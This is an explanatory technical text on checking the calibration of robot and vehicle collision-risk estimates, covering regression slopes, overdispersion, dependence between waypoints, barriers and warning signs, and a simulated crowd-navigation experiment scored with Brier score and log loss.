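When runs differ in length, the usual approach is to fit a slope for the predicted rate and add the logarithm of the exposure as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. *Methods for stratification of person-time and events* describes this for studies that follow patients for different lengths of time. Without the offset, a slope other than 1 would apply to run length as well as to the predicted rate.

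The example also shows why the average squared error is a poor measure of calibration for collision counts. If the counts within each group vary as Poisson counts do, the average squared error per run is about 0.90. Correcting all four predictions perfectly would lower it only to 0.76. Most of the error comes from the randomness of individual runs, so two estimators can have nearly the same squared error even when one is badly calibrated.

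Each interval in the table also has its own chance of missing the true value, so with ten or twenty groups, one or two intervals could easily exclude the predicted count by accident. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, construct limits that hold for all predictions together. They assume that true rates never fall as predictions rise, so they can pool neighbouring groups, and they widen the limits to allow for the number of comparisons. For the invented data, their method gives upper limits of about 1.26 collisions per minute where the prediction is 1.2 and 1.65 where it is 2.0. Only the prediction of 2.0 lies outside its limits, so the evidence of overestimation at 1.2 is weaker than the table suggests.

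### Extra variation and repeated scenes

The interval from 0.59 to 0.92 assumes that the runs are independent and that the variance of each count equals its expected value. Real counts often vary more than this, because runs with the same predicted rate can have different true rates and one crash can push a car into another car.

To check for extra variation, an evaluator squares the difference between each run's count and its fitted value, divides by the fitted value, adds up the results and divides by the number of runs minus two. The answer should be close to 1. If it is 2, the variance of the counts is twice what the Poisson model allows, and the evaluator should multiply the standard errors by the square root of 2. In the example, the interval for the slope would then widen to 0.52–0.99 and only just exclude 1. The evaluator can instead use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance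 is m + k × m² for an expected count m, and estimate the dispersion parameter k from the data. Lyon and colleagues include this parameter among their measures of fit for crash models. Delong and colleagues stress the choice of dispersion estimate, since one that is too small makes the limits too narrow and leads evaluators to reject calibrated predictions too often.

That check can miss the extra variation from repeating a scene. Suppose the true rate in each scene is its predicted rate times a random factor that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 and stays the same in every run of the scene. For one run with a predicted rate of 1, the variance is 1 + 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from the Poisson value of 1. For the total of ten runs, it is 10 + 100 × 0.09, or 19, nearly double the Poisson value. The variance of the total over n runs at predicted rate m is 1 + n × m × 0.09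 times the Poisson value. ReSonAte's validation had about 13 runs per scene at an average rate of 0.83, so scene errors of this size would about double the variance of a scene's total but barely change the variance of single runs.

The remedy is to treat each scene as the independent unit. An evaluator can use cluster-robust standard errors, which add up the errors within each scene and then measure how much those totals vary. Another option is to resample whole scenes with replacement, refit the regression, and repeat this a few thousand times to measure how much the slope varies. Both methods need a reasonable number of scenes. If all 100 runs in the top group came from five scenes, another 100 runs of those scenes would add little information about whether the estimate is too high in other severe scenes.

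Consecutive minutes of one long drive raise a similar problem, because an error at one minute tends to persist into the next. Economists often face this problem with time series such as monthly inflation, for which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses Newey–West standard errors with 12 lags. These allow for correlation between errors up to a year apart. For a car, the number of lags should cover how long weather, traffic or a sensor fault usually lasts.

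### What a slope of one can hide

Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that the name "calibration slope" is misleading. They trace the statistic to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who treated it as a measure of whether predictions vary too much or too little. As an example, they took an equation that predicts the gap between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home, which had a slope of 1.015 in a validation study, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the gap in every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but its slope was still 1.015.

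In the logarithmic regression for collisions, the slope does not reveal a constant multiplicative error. If an estimator predicts exactly twice the true rate in all conditions, log(predicted count) is too high by log 2 everywhere, which changes the intercept to −0.69 but leaves the slope at 1. On the plain scale, the same estimator has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. Adding 0.3 to every correct rate instead leaves the plain slope at 1 and raises the logarithmic slope above 1. On either scale, evaluators therefore need O/E or the intercept as well as the slope.

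Stevens and Poppe also looked at 12 validations of a model for deep-vein thrombosis. The calibration slope had almost no correlation (0.016) with the ratio of expected to observed cases, but a correlation of 0.95 with how well the model ranked patients. Yet of 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported a calibration slope, 17 gave no other measure of calibration.

Reporting both numbers is still not enough if the errors follow a curve. Suppose the four groups in the invented example had produced these counts instead:

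| Predicted rate (per minute) | Predicted collisions | Observed collisions | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 34 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 46 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 230 | 1.15 |
| All runs | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |

The fitted intercept is 0.00 and the slope is 1.00, so the joint test detects no problem, even though the car crashes 70% more often than predicted in the mildest conditions, where it would be most likely to drive on at full speed. A group-by-group comparison does detect the error. Squaring each difference between observed and predicted collisions, dividing by the predicted number and adding the results gives 25.1. A total this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the best-known test of this type, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for yes-or-no outcomes, because its result depends on arbitrary groups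 and does not indicate the direction or size of the error. The table of groups shows both, so it should accompany any such test.

Errors can also cancel between conditions that share the same predicted rate. Seong and Lee found this in the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts three quarters ahead. The joint test did not reject calibration (p = 0.13), and neither did a test of the average error (p = 0.52). But the forecasts tended to be too high when inflation was below the bank's target and too low when it was above, and testing the two cases separately gave strong evidence of error in both. There were only 25 forecasts, so the exact p-values are not very reliable, but the pattern also appeared in forecasts one quarter ahead. A car's risk estimates could have errors that cancel in the same way between daylight and darkness, or between a clear camera and a blocked one.

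### How random error flattens the slope

A slope below 1 does not prove that the estimator's formula exaggerates danger. Random error in the estimate has the same effect. Suppose true collision rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 per minute, and each estimate equals the true rate plus an independent error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected slope on the plain scale is then

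variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of errors) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

The average prediction is still correct, but high predictions are disproportionately overestimates and low predictions are disproportionately underestimates. If the average rate is 1 per minute and both quantities follow a normal distribution, runs with a prediction of 1.8 average 1.64 collisions, and runs with a prediction of 0.4 average 0.52. A controller that used the predictions without correcting them would be slightly too cautious in bad conditions and not cautious enough in good ones.

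Mincer and Zarnowitz saw something similar when they compared predicted and actual changes from one year to the next. The GNP forecasts with a slope of 0.925 had a slope of only 0.766 for changes. The two attributed the lower slopes partly to errors in the base figure, because forecasters did not yet know current GNP accurately when they made their predictions.

Missing information does not flatten the slope in this way. An estimator with no light sensor might predict a rate of 1 for a street where the true rate is 0.5 by day and 1.5 by night. If half the runs are at night, the true rate averages 1, so the street's point still lies on the diagonal and the slope can be 1.

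The amount of random error depends on which number the evaluator tests. Suppose the error in a single reading of the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.0, and errors are independent between readings. The error in an average of 16 readings then has a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a slope of 0.8, as above. A single reading gives a slope of 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. A validation that averages the estimate over a minute may therefore find a slope fairly close to one even if the score is mostly noise at the moment a controller uses it. The evaluator should test the number that triggers the controller's action, with the same smoothing.

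Noise may have helped lower ReSonAte's slope to 0.520 over all runs, but to account for the entire shortfall from one, the error variance would have to be 92% as large as the variance of the true rates. Some other fault would also have to explain why the predictions are too high overall, because independent errors that average zero cannot cause that.

### Fitting only part of the range

When an estimate looks good at low rates and bad at high ones, it is tempting to fit the regression only where it looks good. In the first invented data set, the result depends heavily on where the fit stops:

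| Highest predicted rate included | O/E | Slope (log scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.47–1.38 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57–1.07 |
| 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.92 |

An evaluator who stopped at 0.6 or 1.2 could report that the slope did not differ significantly from 1. This is partly because the estimate really is better at low rates, but also because the narrower range contains fewer collisions and less variation in the predictions, which widens the interval for the slope. An interval from 0.47 to 1.38 is compatible with perfect calibration and also with an estimator whose predictions are much too spread out. Delong and colleagues construct two tests, one that starts by assuming calibration, as is usual, and one in which the data have to support calibration. A claim that an estimate is safe to use within some range needs the second test.

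If the evaluator picks the cut after seeing the plot, even the stated 95% interval is wrong, because it does not allow for this selection. Chance moves every group's count up or down, and a cut that excludes the groups furthest from the diagonal also excludes those whose counts chance moved furthest from it.

An evaluator may have a legitimate reason to restrict the range. For example, if a vehicle always stops when its predicted rate reaches 0.5, accuracy at 2.0 has no practical importance. The evaluator can then write down the limit of 0.5 before the runs begin and report the full range as well. The restriction must apply to the predicted rate, not the observed count. Dropping runs with more than one collision would remove both the runs that had bad luck and the runs where the estimator underestimated the danger, which would make almost any estimator appear too cautious.

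Splits by condition should also use only information available at the time of the forecast. Seong and Lee divided the bank's forecasts by whether inflation was below the target when each was made, which the bank knew at the time. They criticise studies that instead divide forecasts by officially dated recessions, because statisticians set those dates only afterwards. For a vehicle, the category "runs in which the camera failed unnoticed" is useful for diagnosing a fault, but a controller could not use it to decide when to trust the score.

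### From a line to a curve

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration. They define them for yes-or-no outcomes, but the same levels apply to collision rates:

| Level | Requirement for collision rates | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total predicted collisions match the total observed | O/E |
| Weak | There is also no general tendency for predictions to be too extreme or too moderate | Intercept and slope |
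| Moderate | Among runs with the same predicted rate, the average observed rate equals it | Groups or a flexible curve |
| Strong | Predicted and observed rates agree for every combination of inputs | Rarely possible |

The test for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 therefore establishes only weak calibration. The second invented data set has weak but not moderate calibration. Van Calster and colleagues showed the same thing with 10,000 simulated patients by fitting a model that used the raw value of a biomarker where its logarithm was correct. The intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, but a flexible curve revealed the error. Those values were guaranteed, because a logistic model fitted by maximum likelihood always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it. The same holds for a Poisson model with a logarithmic scale, so a collision estimator of that type would automatically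 pass the test on its own training runs.

Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one, if the risk threshold correctly reflects the harms of the two kinds of mistake. Weak calibration alone does not guarantee this.

Evaluators check for moderate calibration without fixed groups by fitting a flexible curve. One common method, loess, estimates the observed rate at each predicted value from runs with similar predictions, giving the nearest runs the most weight. The curve can follow changes in the data's shape, but it is unreliable where runs are scarce. De Cock Campo showed this by comparing 1,000 simulated counts with the true rates that generated them, which are calibrated by definition. The curve stayed near the diagonal at low rates but drifted away at high ones, where it depended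 on a few observations and had wide confidence limits. A curve that leaves the diagonal at the top of the range is therefore weak evidence of overestimation unless its confidence limits also exclude the diagonal.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, test calibration without grouping or smoothing. They sort the cases from the lowest prediction to the highest and keep a running total of observed minus predicted events. If the predictions are moderately calibrated, the total behaves like a random walk around zero. Its final value measures the average error. To test the shape, they subtract the straight line joining the start and end of the walk and use the largest remaining departure from zero. In their simulations with curved errors, the joint test of intercept and slope sometimes had little power to detect them. Lyon and colleagues'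 tool similarly plots cumulative residuals for road crashes.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau developed their test for yes-or-no outcomes, but the calculation also works for Poisson counts if the predicted count is used as the variance. In the second invented data set, the running total is +14 after the mildest group, 0 after the next, −30 after the third and 0 at the end. The largest departure is 30, or 1.5 times the square root of the 400 predicted collisions, and a calibrated estimator would produce one that large about 2% of the time. The intercept and slope showed no problem in the same counts.

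Strong calibration is out of reach for most systems. Van Calster and colleagues used only four predictors with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. In a validation set of 100 simulated patients, many of those combinations had a single patient. ReSonAte's six camera detectors and five bands of rain allow 320 combinations, before counting the continuous output of its assurance monitor. If the 608 validation runs were spread evenly, each combination would have fewer than two. An evaluator can test only a few splits, such as heavy rain or a blurred right camera, and should choose them before the runs for the same reason as the range.

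## How combining probabilities distorts a risk estimate

A calibration test can show that a risk estimate is too high or too low, but not why. One common cause is the way the estimator combines smaller probabilities. Even if each of them is correct, the result can be off by a factor of ten or more if the estimator treats related events as independent. This mistake usually makes the estimate too high when the estimator combines collision probabilities along a path, and too low when it combines the probabilities that several barriers will fail. When the estimator combines warning signs, the same mistake can exaggerate both danger and safety.

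### Along a path

A robot never follows its planned path exactly, so a planner has to estimate how likely the robot is to hit an obstacle. Most planners pick a series of waypoints, calculate the probability that the robot overlaps an obstacle at each one, and combine the results into a collision probability for the whole path.

Suppose a path has 20 waypoints with a 5% collision risk at each. Adding the risks gives a collision probability of 1.00 for the whole path. Treating the waypoints as independent gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. But the robot may have misjudged its position by the same amount all along the path, so that it overlaps an obstacle at every waypoint or at none. The true probability is then 0.05.

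| Risk at each of 20 waypoints | Sum | Independent waypoints | Fully dependent waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.0198 | 0.001 |

At 0.1% per waypoint, the sum and the independent product almost agree, but only because two separate collisions on one path would be very rare. An engineer could mistake this agreement for confirmation that the estimate is right. If the waypoints are fully dependent, both figures are about 20 times too high.

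The sum is really the expected number of waypoints at which the robot overlaps an obstacle:

sum of waypoint risks = probability of a collision × average number of overlapping waypoints on a path that collides.

In the fully dependent case, the sum is 0.05 × 20 = 1.00. The sum equals the collision probability only if a colliding path overlaps at exactly one waypoint. Otherwise it is too high. The product that assumes independence can instead be too low. If the 20 events were mutually exclusive, one of them would be certain to happen, but the product would still give 0.64.

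The right assumption depends on the hazard. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023) describes falling debris as close to independent, because each moment brings new rocks. A stationary pillar whose position is uncertain is at the other extreme. A boat in a minefield is between the two. It can hit a mine only in water it has newly entered, but the mines drift, so a return trip along the same route is not necessarily safe.

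### Measured errors

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured the errors by simulating whole trajectories. Each simulated run adds random disturbances and sensor noise, lets the robot's controller correct for them, and records whether the robot hits anything. The share of runs with a collision estimates the path's probability, and any dependence between waypoints is already in the simulated motion. The planner aimed for a collision probability of 1%. These are averages over 400 planning runs for each robot:

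| Simulated robot | Whole trajectories | Sum | Independent product | Conditional product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, controlled by velocity | 1.01% | 22.67% | 20.35% | 2.04% |
| Three dimensions, controlled by acceleration | 0.66% | 12.26% | 11.68% | 0.59% |

For the first robot, adding the waypoint risks gives a collision risk about 22 times too high, and combining them as if they were independent is only slightly more accurate. If the individual waypoint risks were exact, a typical colliding path would overlap an obstacle at about 22 of its roughly 100 waypoints.

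Placing waypoints closer together makes the distortion worse. Halving the distance between them roughly doubles the sum, although the robot's motion is the same. Janson and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed errors, as waypoints are added, the sum grows without limit and the estimate from the independent product approaches 1, however safe the path is.

The conditional product uses the probability of a collision at each waypoint given that none has happened earlier. It would be exact if the planner knew those probabilities, but the planner approximates them with normal distributions. The resulting estimate was about twice the true value for the first robot and slightly too low for the second. With more waypoints, the error could reach a factor of five or more.

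Waypoint methods can also miss collisions, because a robot may pass a narrow obstacle between two waypoints without coming close to it at either. Finer spacing reduces this error but increases the error from dependence, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* that no waypoint method, including summing the waypoint probabilities, is guaranteed to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

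Paiola and colleagues demonstrated both errors with one example. A disc-shaped robot crosses a room containing a round obstacle whose position is uncertain. It takes either a straight path through the obstacle's expected location or one of two curved paths around it. The sum was usually too high, but with 25 waypoints it was too low for the straight path. The straight path is 5 units long and the radii of robot and obstacle add up to 0.1, so the robot collides if the obstacle's centre lies in a strip about 5 units long and 0.2 wide. The sum covers this strip with one disc of radius 0.1 per waypoint. With 25 waypoints, the discs cover about 79% of the strip, and the sum leaves out collisions in the gaps. With 300 waypoints, the discs have more than nine times the area of the strip, so the sum counts most of it many times.

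The study tested three paths at ten levels of uncertainty. Adding the collision probabilities at 50 waypoints gave a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 and a largest error of 0.28. Dividing the room into a fine grid and treating the cells as independent gave errors of 0.52 and 0.78, respectively. The study's own formula, risk density, multiplies the combined radius of the robot and obstacle by an integral along the path and needs no waypoints. Its root-mean-square error was 0.11.

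The same formula did less well when an optimiser used it to choose paths. The optimiser looked for the shortest path with an estimated collision probability of at most 0.2, and the formula underestimated the risk of every path chosen. This may be partly because an optimiser that favours short paths with low estimates tends to find those whose risk the formula understates. An evaluator should therefore test an estimate on the paths that the planner selects, as well as on a fixed set.

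In Weiss and Behl's racing simulations, the average error was 0.450 for the independent product, 0.398 for a sum that gave less weight to later moments, and 0.065 for their Poisson method. The Poisson method treats a small overlap probability at one instant as a collision rate of the same size per second, which works best if a typical overlap lasts about one second.

Planners must also combine the risks from different obstacles. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), for example, assumes that obstacles are independent once the planner has predicted their movements. People walking in a group would violate this assumption. If they turn towards the robot together, multiplying their individual probabilities counts one event several times.

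### What accurate path risks cost

Simulating whole trajectories avoids these approximations, but it takes many runs when collisions are rare. Estimating a 1% probability to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 ordinary simulations. Janson and colleagues reduced the number by pushing the simulated robot towards obstacles and weighting each collision to reflect how likely its disturbances really were. Their planner needed about 2,000 runs in total for the two-dimensional robot. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) extended the idea to a simulated aeroplane with a collision probability of 0.4%. Fewer than 500 runs, taking one to two seconds, gave a usable estimate with a confidence interval. The interval covers only the sampling error, so it would be just as narrow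 if the assumed disturbances were wrong.

Janson and colleagues note that the approximations may still rank paths well, so a planner that only has to choose the safest path does not need this accuracy. Even under a fixed limit on collision probability, a large overestimate may do little harm, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off so quickly that moving slightly further from an obstacle can cut the risk tenfold. The overestimate becomes a serious problem when the extra clearance makes a gap between obstacles impassable, because the planner then takes a long detour or finds no permitted path at all.

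### Across barriers

With barriers, a collision requires every safeguard to fail, and ignoring dependence usually has the opposite effect. Suppose two safeguards each fail in 10% of threats. If they fail independently, both fail in 1%. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first has failed, both fail in 5%, so the estimate is five times too low. The correct calculation is

probability that both fail = probability that the first fails × probability that the second fails when the first has failed.

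Testing the two safeguards separately cannot show how often they fail together. If each fails in 100 of 1,000 threats, both could fail in anywhere from 0 to 100 of them.

Shared conditions are an obvious cause of joint failures. Suppose one threat in five occurs in fog, and each safeguard fails 42% of the time in fog and 2% of the time in clear air. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is again 10%. Even if the safeguards are independent in any given weather, both fail in 17.6% of foggy threats and 0.04% of clear ones, or 3.6% overall. An estimator that accounts for fog can calculate the foggy and clear figures correctly, while one that multiplies the overall rates gets 1%.

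ReSonAte accounts for some shared conditions because its braking probability changes with rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues similarly estimate each barrier's success in each recorded state from calibration runs and store the values in lookup tables. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may leave too little time for either the driving network or the emergency brakes to respond, and neither rain measurements nor camera detectors would reveal this.

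The most direct remedy is to measure the reliability of the second barrier (the brakes) only in threats where the first (the network) has failed on its own. Switching the network off for the test would overstate the brakes' reliability, because they would also be tested on the easy threats that the network normally handles.

Dependence between barriers matters most when the predicted risk is low. In the earlier ReSonAte example, there are three threats per minute, and the network fails in 28% of them and the brakes in 17%. Multiplying these gives 0.14 collisions per minute, but if the brakes failed only when the network did, the rate would be 0.5. If the barriers fail 57% and 95% of the time instead, the product is 54% and the largest possible joint failure rate is 57%, so multiplying understates the joint rate by at most three percentage points. Joint failures might therefore help explain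 why ReSonAte's predictions tended to be too low in mild conditions, but they cannot explain predictions that are too high in bad conditions.

### Across warning signs

ReSonAte also combines several warning signs, such as a blurred camera image and a high output from its assurance monitor, into one success probability for the driving network. Bayes' rule leads to its formula if the signs are independent in two senses: among all cases, and among the cases in which the barrier succeeds. For two signs,

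P(success | both signs) = P(success) × [P(sign 1 | success) / P(sign 1)] × [P(sign 2 | success) / P(sign 2)].

Bayes' rule also makes each bracket equal to P(success | sign) / P(success). With n signs, the formula therefore becomes

P(success | all signs) = P(success | sign 1) × … × P(success | sign n) / P(success)ⁿ⁻¹.

The exponent is easy to get wrong by one. A check is to set n to 1, where the formula must return P(success | sign 1). If the exponent were n, the formula would return 50% for a sign that implied 40% success when the baseline was 80%. The formula that Ramakrishna and colleagues fitted has the correct exponent, since it combines seven signs and divides by the baseline of 0.4 six times.

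Suppose a barrier succeeds in 80% of all cases, and either of two signs alone implies a 40% chance of success. The formula combines them as 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 20%. That may be about right if the signs have unrelated causes. But if the same dirty lens causes both, the second sign adds no information and the true chance is still 40%. With two threats per minute and no other barrier, the formula then predicts 1.6 collisions per minute when the true rate is 1.2.

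Repeated counting also makes good conditions look too good. If the fault is present in 10% of cases, the success rate without it must be 84.4% for the overall figure to be 80%. The formula counts the absence of the fault twice as well:

| Condition | True success | Calculated success | True collisions per minute | Predicted collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, neither sign present | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
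| Fault, both signs present | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

A straight line through the two conditions is

true rate = 0.17 + 0.64 × predicted rate.

This line has an intercept above zero and a slope below one, like ReSonAte's line over all runs. The average error depends on how common the fault is. When the fault affects 10% of runs, as in the calibration data, the average prediction is slightly too low. If it affects half of the validation runs, the average prediction is about 20% too high.

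The formula can even produce probabilities above 1. With the same baseline of 80%, two favourable signs that each imply 95% success give 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.8, or 1.13, which implies a negative collision rate. The signs therefore cannot satisfy both independence assumptions, and capping the result at 1 would hide the error without correcting it.

A common alternative multiplies the odds of success by a factor for each sign, assuming that the signs are independent among successes and among failures. The result is always a probability between 0 and 1, but this method can still count the same evidence more than once. In the example, the baseline odds of success are 4 to 1. The two bad signs each divide the odds by 6, leaving 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of success. The predicted rate rises to 1.8 per minute, even further from the true rate of 1.2.

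### Possible causes of ReSonAte's overestimation

ReSonAte's predictions in bad conditions may be too high because it counts related faults more than once. Blurring a camera triggers its blur detector and may also raise the output of the assurance monitor, which responds to unfamiliar images. For Ramakrishna and colleagues' car, either a blurred right camera or a monitor output of 20 lowers the network's success probability to about 0.43, and the formula gives about 0.26 when both occur. If the blur also caused the monitor output, the true probability would probably still be about 0.43. The network would then fail in 57% of threats rather than the predicted 74%, so the predicted collision rate would be 30% too high. This would explain part of the overestimation at a predicted rate of 2, where ReSonAte's fitted line implies that the prediction is about 50% too high.

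To test this directly, researchers could blur the right camera, present one threat per run, and keep the runs in which the monitor's output also rose to about 20. In 100 such runs across varied scenes, the formula predicts about 26 successes and the shared-fault explanation about 43. Chance typically shifts either count by four or five, so the two predictions should be easy to tell apart. Researchers could also remove the blur detectors from the formula, refit the rest on the calibration runs, and recompute the predictions for the original 608 runs. If repeated counting causes the excess at high rates, that excess should then shrink.

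The braking estimates for heavy rain could have a similar effect, since they may rest on only 22 and 16 trials without a success, but small samples alone probably cannot explain an excess this large. If the brakes worked 30% of the time, a run of 22 trials would contain no successes only about once in 2,500 runs. The two results are reasonably compatible with true success rates of up to about 13% and 17% respectively, which would make the predictions only 10% to 14% too high. For the error to be larger, the calibration runs would have to be systematically harder for the brakes than the validation runs. Laplace's rule is not the cause, because it raises an estimated success rate of zero and so lowers the predicted risk.

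The researchers could distinguish repeated counting from a bad braking estimate by running the car in light and heavy rain, with clear cameras and with one blurred. If the formula counts faults twice, predictions should be too high with the blurred camera in both kinds of rain, whereas if the braking estimate is wrong, they should be too high in heavy rain even with clear cameras. The test would need fewer runs if the researchers counted network and brake failures separately instead of counting only collisions.

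Random error in the estimates is a third possibility, since it flattens the slope even when the formula is right. Researchers can test for it with repeated runs of the same scene. They would select scenes in which one run had a very high prediction, then look at the predictions from the other runs. If random error is responsible, those predictions should be lower on average and match the observed collisions. If they are equally high and there are still too few collisions, the error is systematic.

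## Wrong input uncertainty: a robot among pedestrians

Even a correct formula gives a wrong collision probability if its inputs are wrong. A mobile robot can't measure its own position exactly or predict exactly where the people around it will walk, so its software attaches an uncertainty to each position. If the stated uncertainty is too small, the estimate leaves out collisions that the robot's real errors make possible. Stating too much uncertainty can also lower the predicted risk.

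### From uncertain positions to a limit on risk

In May 2026, Benjamin Serfling, Konrad Doll and Kati Radkhah-Lens tested both mistakes on a simulated robot in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*. Their planner runs 20 times a second. Each time, it generates 400 random variations on its previous plan, each covering the next two seconds in 40 steps, and calculates a collision probability for every step. It then averages the 400 plans, giving most weight to those with low risk and good progress, and carries out the first command of the averaged plan.

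The planner describes the robot's position with a normal distribution and each pedestrian's future position with another. The pedestrian distributions widen as the planner predicts further ahead. The robot has a radius of 0.3 metres and each pedestrian 0.5, so the collision probability at a given moment is the probability that their true centres are less than 0.8 metres apart. If the two position errors are independent, their variances add, so standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 metres combine to 0.5. A pedestrian whose estimated position is 2 metres away then has a 0.5% chance of overlapping the robot. With a combined standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance is 5%.

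A collision-risk estimate can be wrong even when the uncertainty for each position is correct, if the position errors are correlated. In simulations in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026), the errors of two robot modules had a correlation of 0.9. At a risk threshold of 0.05, a robot that treated the errors as independent had 43.3 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 11.7 for one that used the true correlation. When the correlation was −0.9, treating the errors as independent made the robot too cautious, and it stopped for an average of 10.8 steps when about 6.7 would have been enough.

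A chance constraint is a limit on the collision probability, here 5% at every step. If the stated uncertainties are right, a robot that satisfies it will overlap a pedestrian in at most 5% of steps on average. A 45-second run has 900 steps, so the constraint would allow an average of 45 steps of overlap, or more than two seconds. The constraint does not limit the probability of a collision over the whole run, and, as with waypoints, adding up the step risks would not give that probability.

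Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* that this type of planner can't guarantee that it will meet even the risk limit for each step. It may reject every plan that is too risky, but it then averages the remaining plans, and the average of one that passes a pedestrian on the left and one that passes on the right can go straight through the pedestrian.

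Serfling and colleagues' published formulas are also inconsistent about the limit. Their constraint caps the risk at 5%, but their rule for discarding plans applies only above 95%. If the software follows that rule, it hardly ever discards a plan, and only the planner's penalty on predicted risk keeps the robot away from people.

### The crowd experiment

The simulated robot drove 36 metres along a featureless corridor 6 metres wide while pedestrians walked past it or across its path. The tests used three crowd densities, and the pedestrians followed a model of walking behaviour that the planner had no access to. With default uncertainties and at least 100 runs per configuration, the robot reached its goal in 78% of runs in the densest crowd, compared with 50% under Trevisan and colleagues' planner, which ignores uncertainty about the robot's own position.

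Serfling and colleagues then deliberately made the stated uncertainties too small ("overconfident") or too large ("underconfident"), separately for the robot and the pedestrians. This gave four combinations in each crowd, or twelve settings in all. At every step they compared the predicted risk for the next step, 0.05 seconds ahead, with whether the robot came within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian. These are the results for the densest crowd:

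| Pedestrian uncertainty | Robot uncertainty | Average predicted risk | Steps in collision | Runs reaching the goal | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.72% | 0.0472 | 1.041 |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.25% | 0.0530 | 1.161 |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.41% | 0.0348 | 0.127 |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.33% | 0.0448 | 0.197 |

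The observed collision frequency was above the average predicted risk in all twelve settings, including those where both uncertainties were too large. It was 1.8 times the prediction in the best case and more than 100 times in the worst. Results varied too little between runs for chance to explain any of these gaps. Yet the robot was in collision for less than 5% of steps in eleven of the twelve settings, so anyone who compared the results only with the 5% limit would have concluded that the planner was working.

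The most cautious setting, with pedestrian uncertainty too large and robot uncertainty too small, also looks safer in the table than it was. The robot spent a smaller share of its steps in collision than when both uncertainties were too small, but its runs took 57 seconds instead of 47. In both settings, it spent about 2.3 seconds of each run too close to someone.

The predictions were too low even when the stated uncertainties were too large, which overconfidence cannot explain. A more likely cause is that the planner and the evaluation define a collision differently. According to the published formulas, the planner calculates the risk over a square with sides of 0.8 metres. The evaluation counts a collision at any distance below 0.8 metres, which covers a circle with about three times the area. A pedestrian 0.7 metres to the robot's side therefore counts as a collision but lies outside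 the square. When the uncertainty is large, the probability is roughly proportional to the area, so this mismatch alone could make the predictions about three times too low. In the cautious setting, collisions were 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent as predicted, depending on the crowd.

The evaluation also counts proximity as a collision. A radius of 0.5 metres leaves some space around a person's body, so many of these collisions were probably near misses. The averages may cover only the runs in which the robot reached its goal, since Serfling and colleagues averaged their baseline results that way. If so, the second row of the table leaves out more than half of the runs, and how often collisions occurred in those runs is unknown.

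### Brier score and log loss

The last two columns of the table give the Brier score and log loss of the predictions, each averaged over all steps. For each step, let p be the predicted probability of a collision, and let c be 1 if a collision occurred and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of (p − c)². Log loss is the average of a term that equals −ln p if a collision occurred and −ln(1 − p) if not. Lower is better for both. A prediction of 10% adds 0.81 to the Brier total if a collision follows and 0.01 if it does not. For log loss, the figures are 2.30 and 0.11.

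Statisticians call both scores "proper", because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the prediction. The second comes from the randomness of the outcome, so a Brier score means little without a comparison, and a natural one is a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency. In the densest crowd, with both uncertainties too small, predicting 4.82% at every step would score 0.0482 × 0.9518, or 0.0459. The planner scored slightly worse, at 0.0472, although it was tracking every pedestrian's position. In the cautious setting, the planner scored 0.0348 and the constant 0.0390, so the planner's predictions were useful there. Across all twelve settings, the planner scored better than the constant whenever the pedestrian uncertainty was too large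 and never when it was too small. As in the ReSonAte experiment, the comparison slightly favours the constant.

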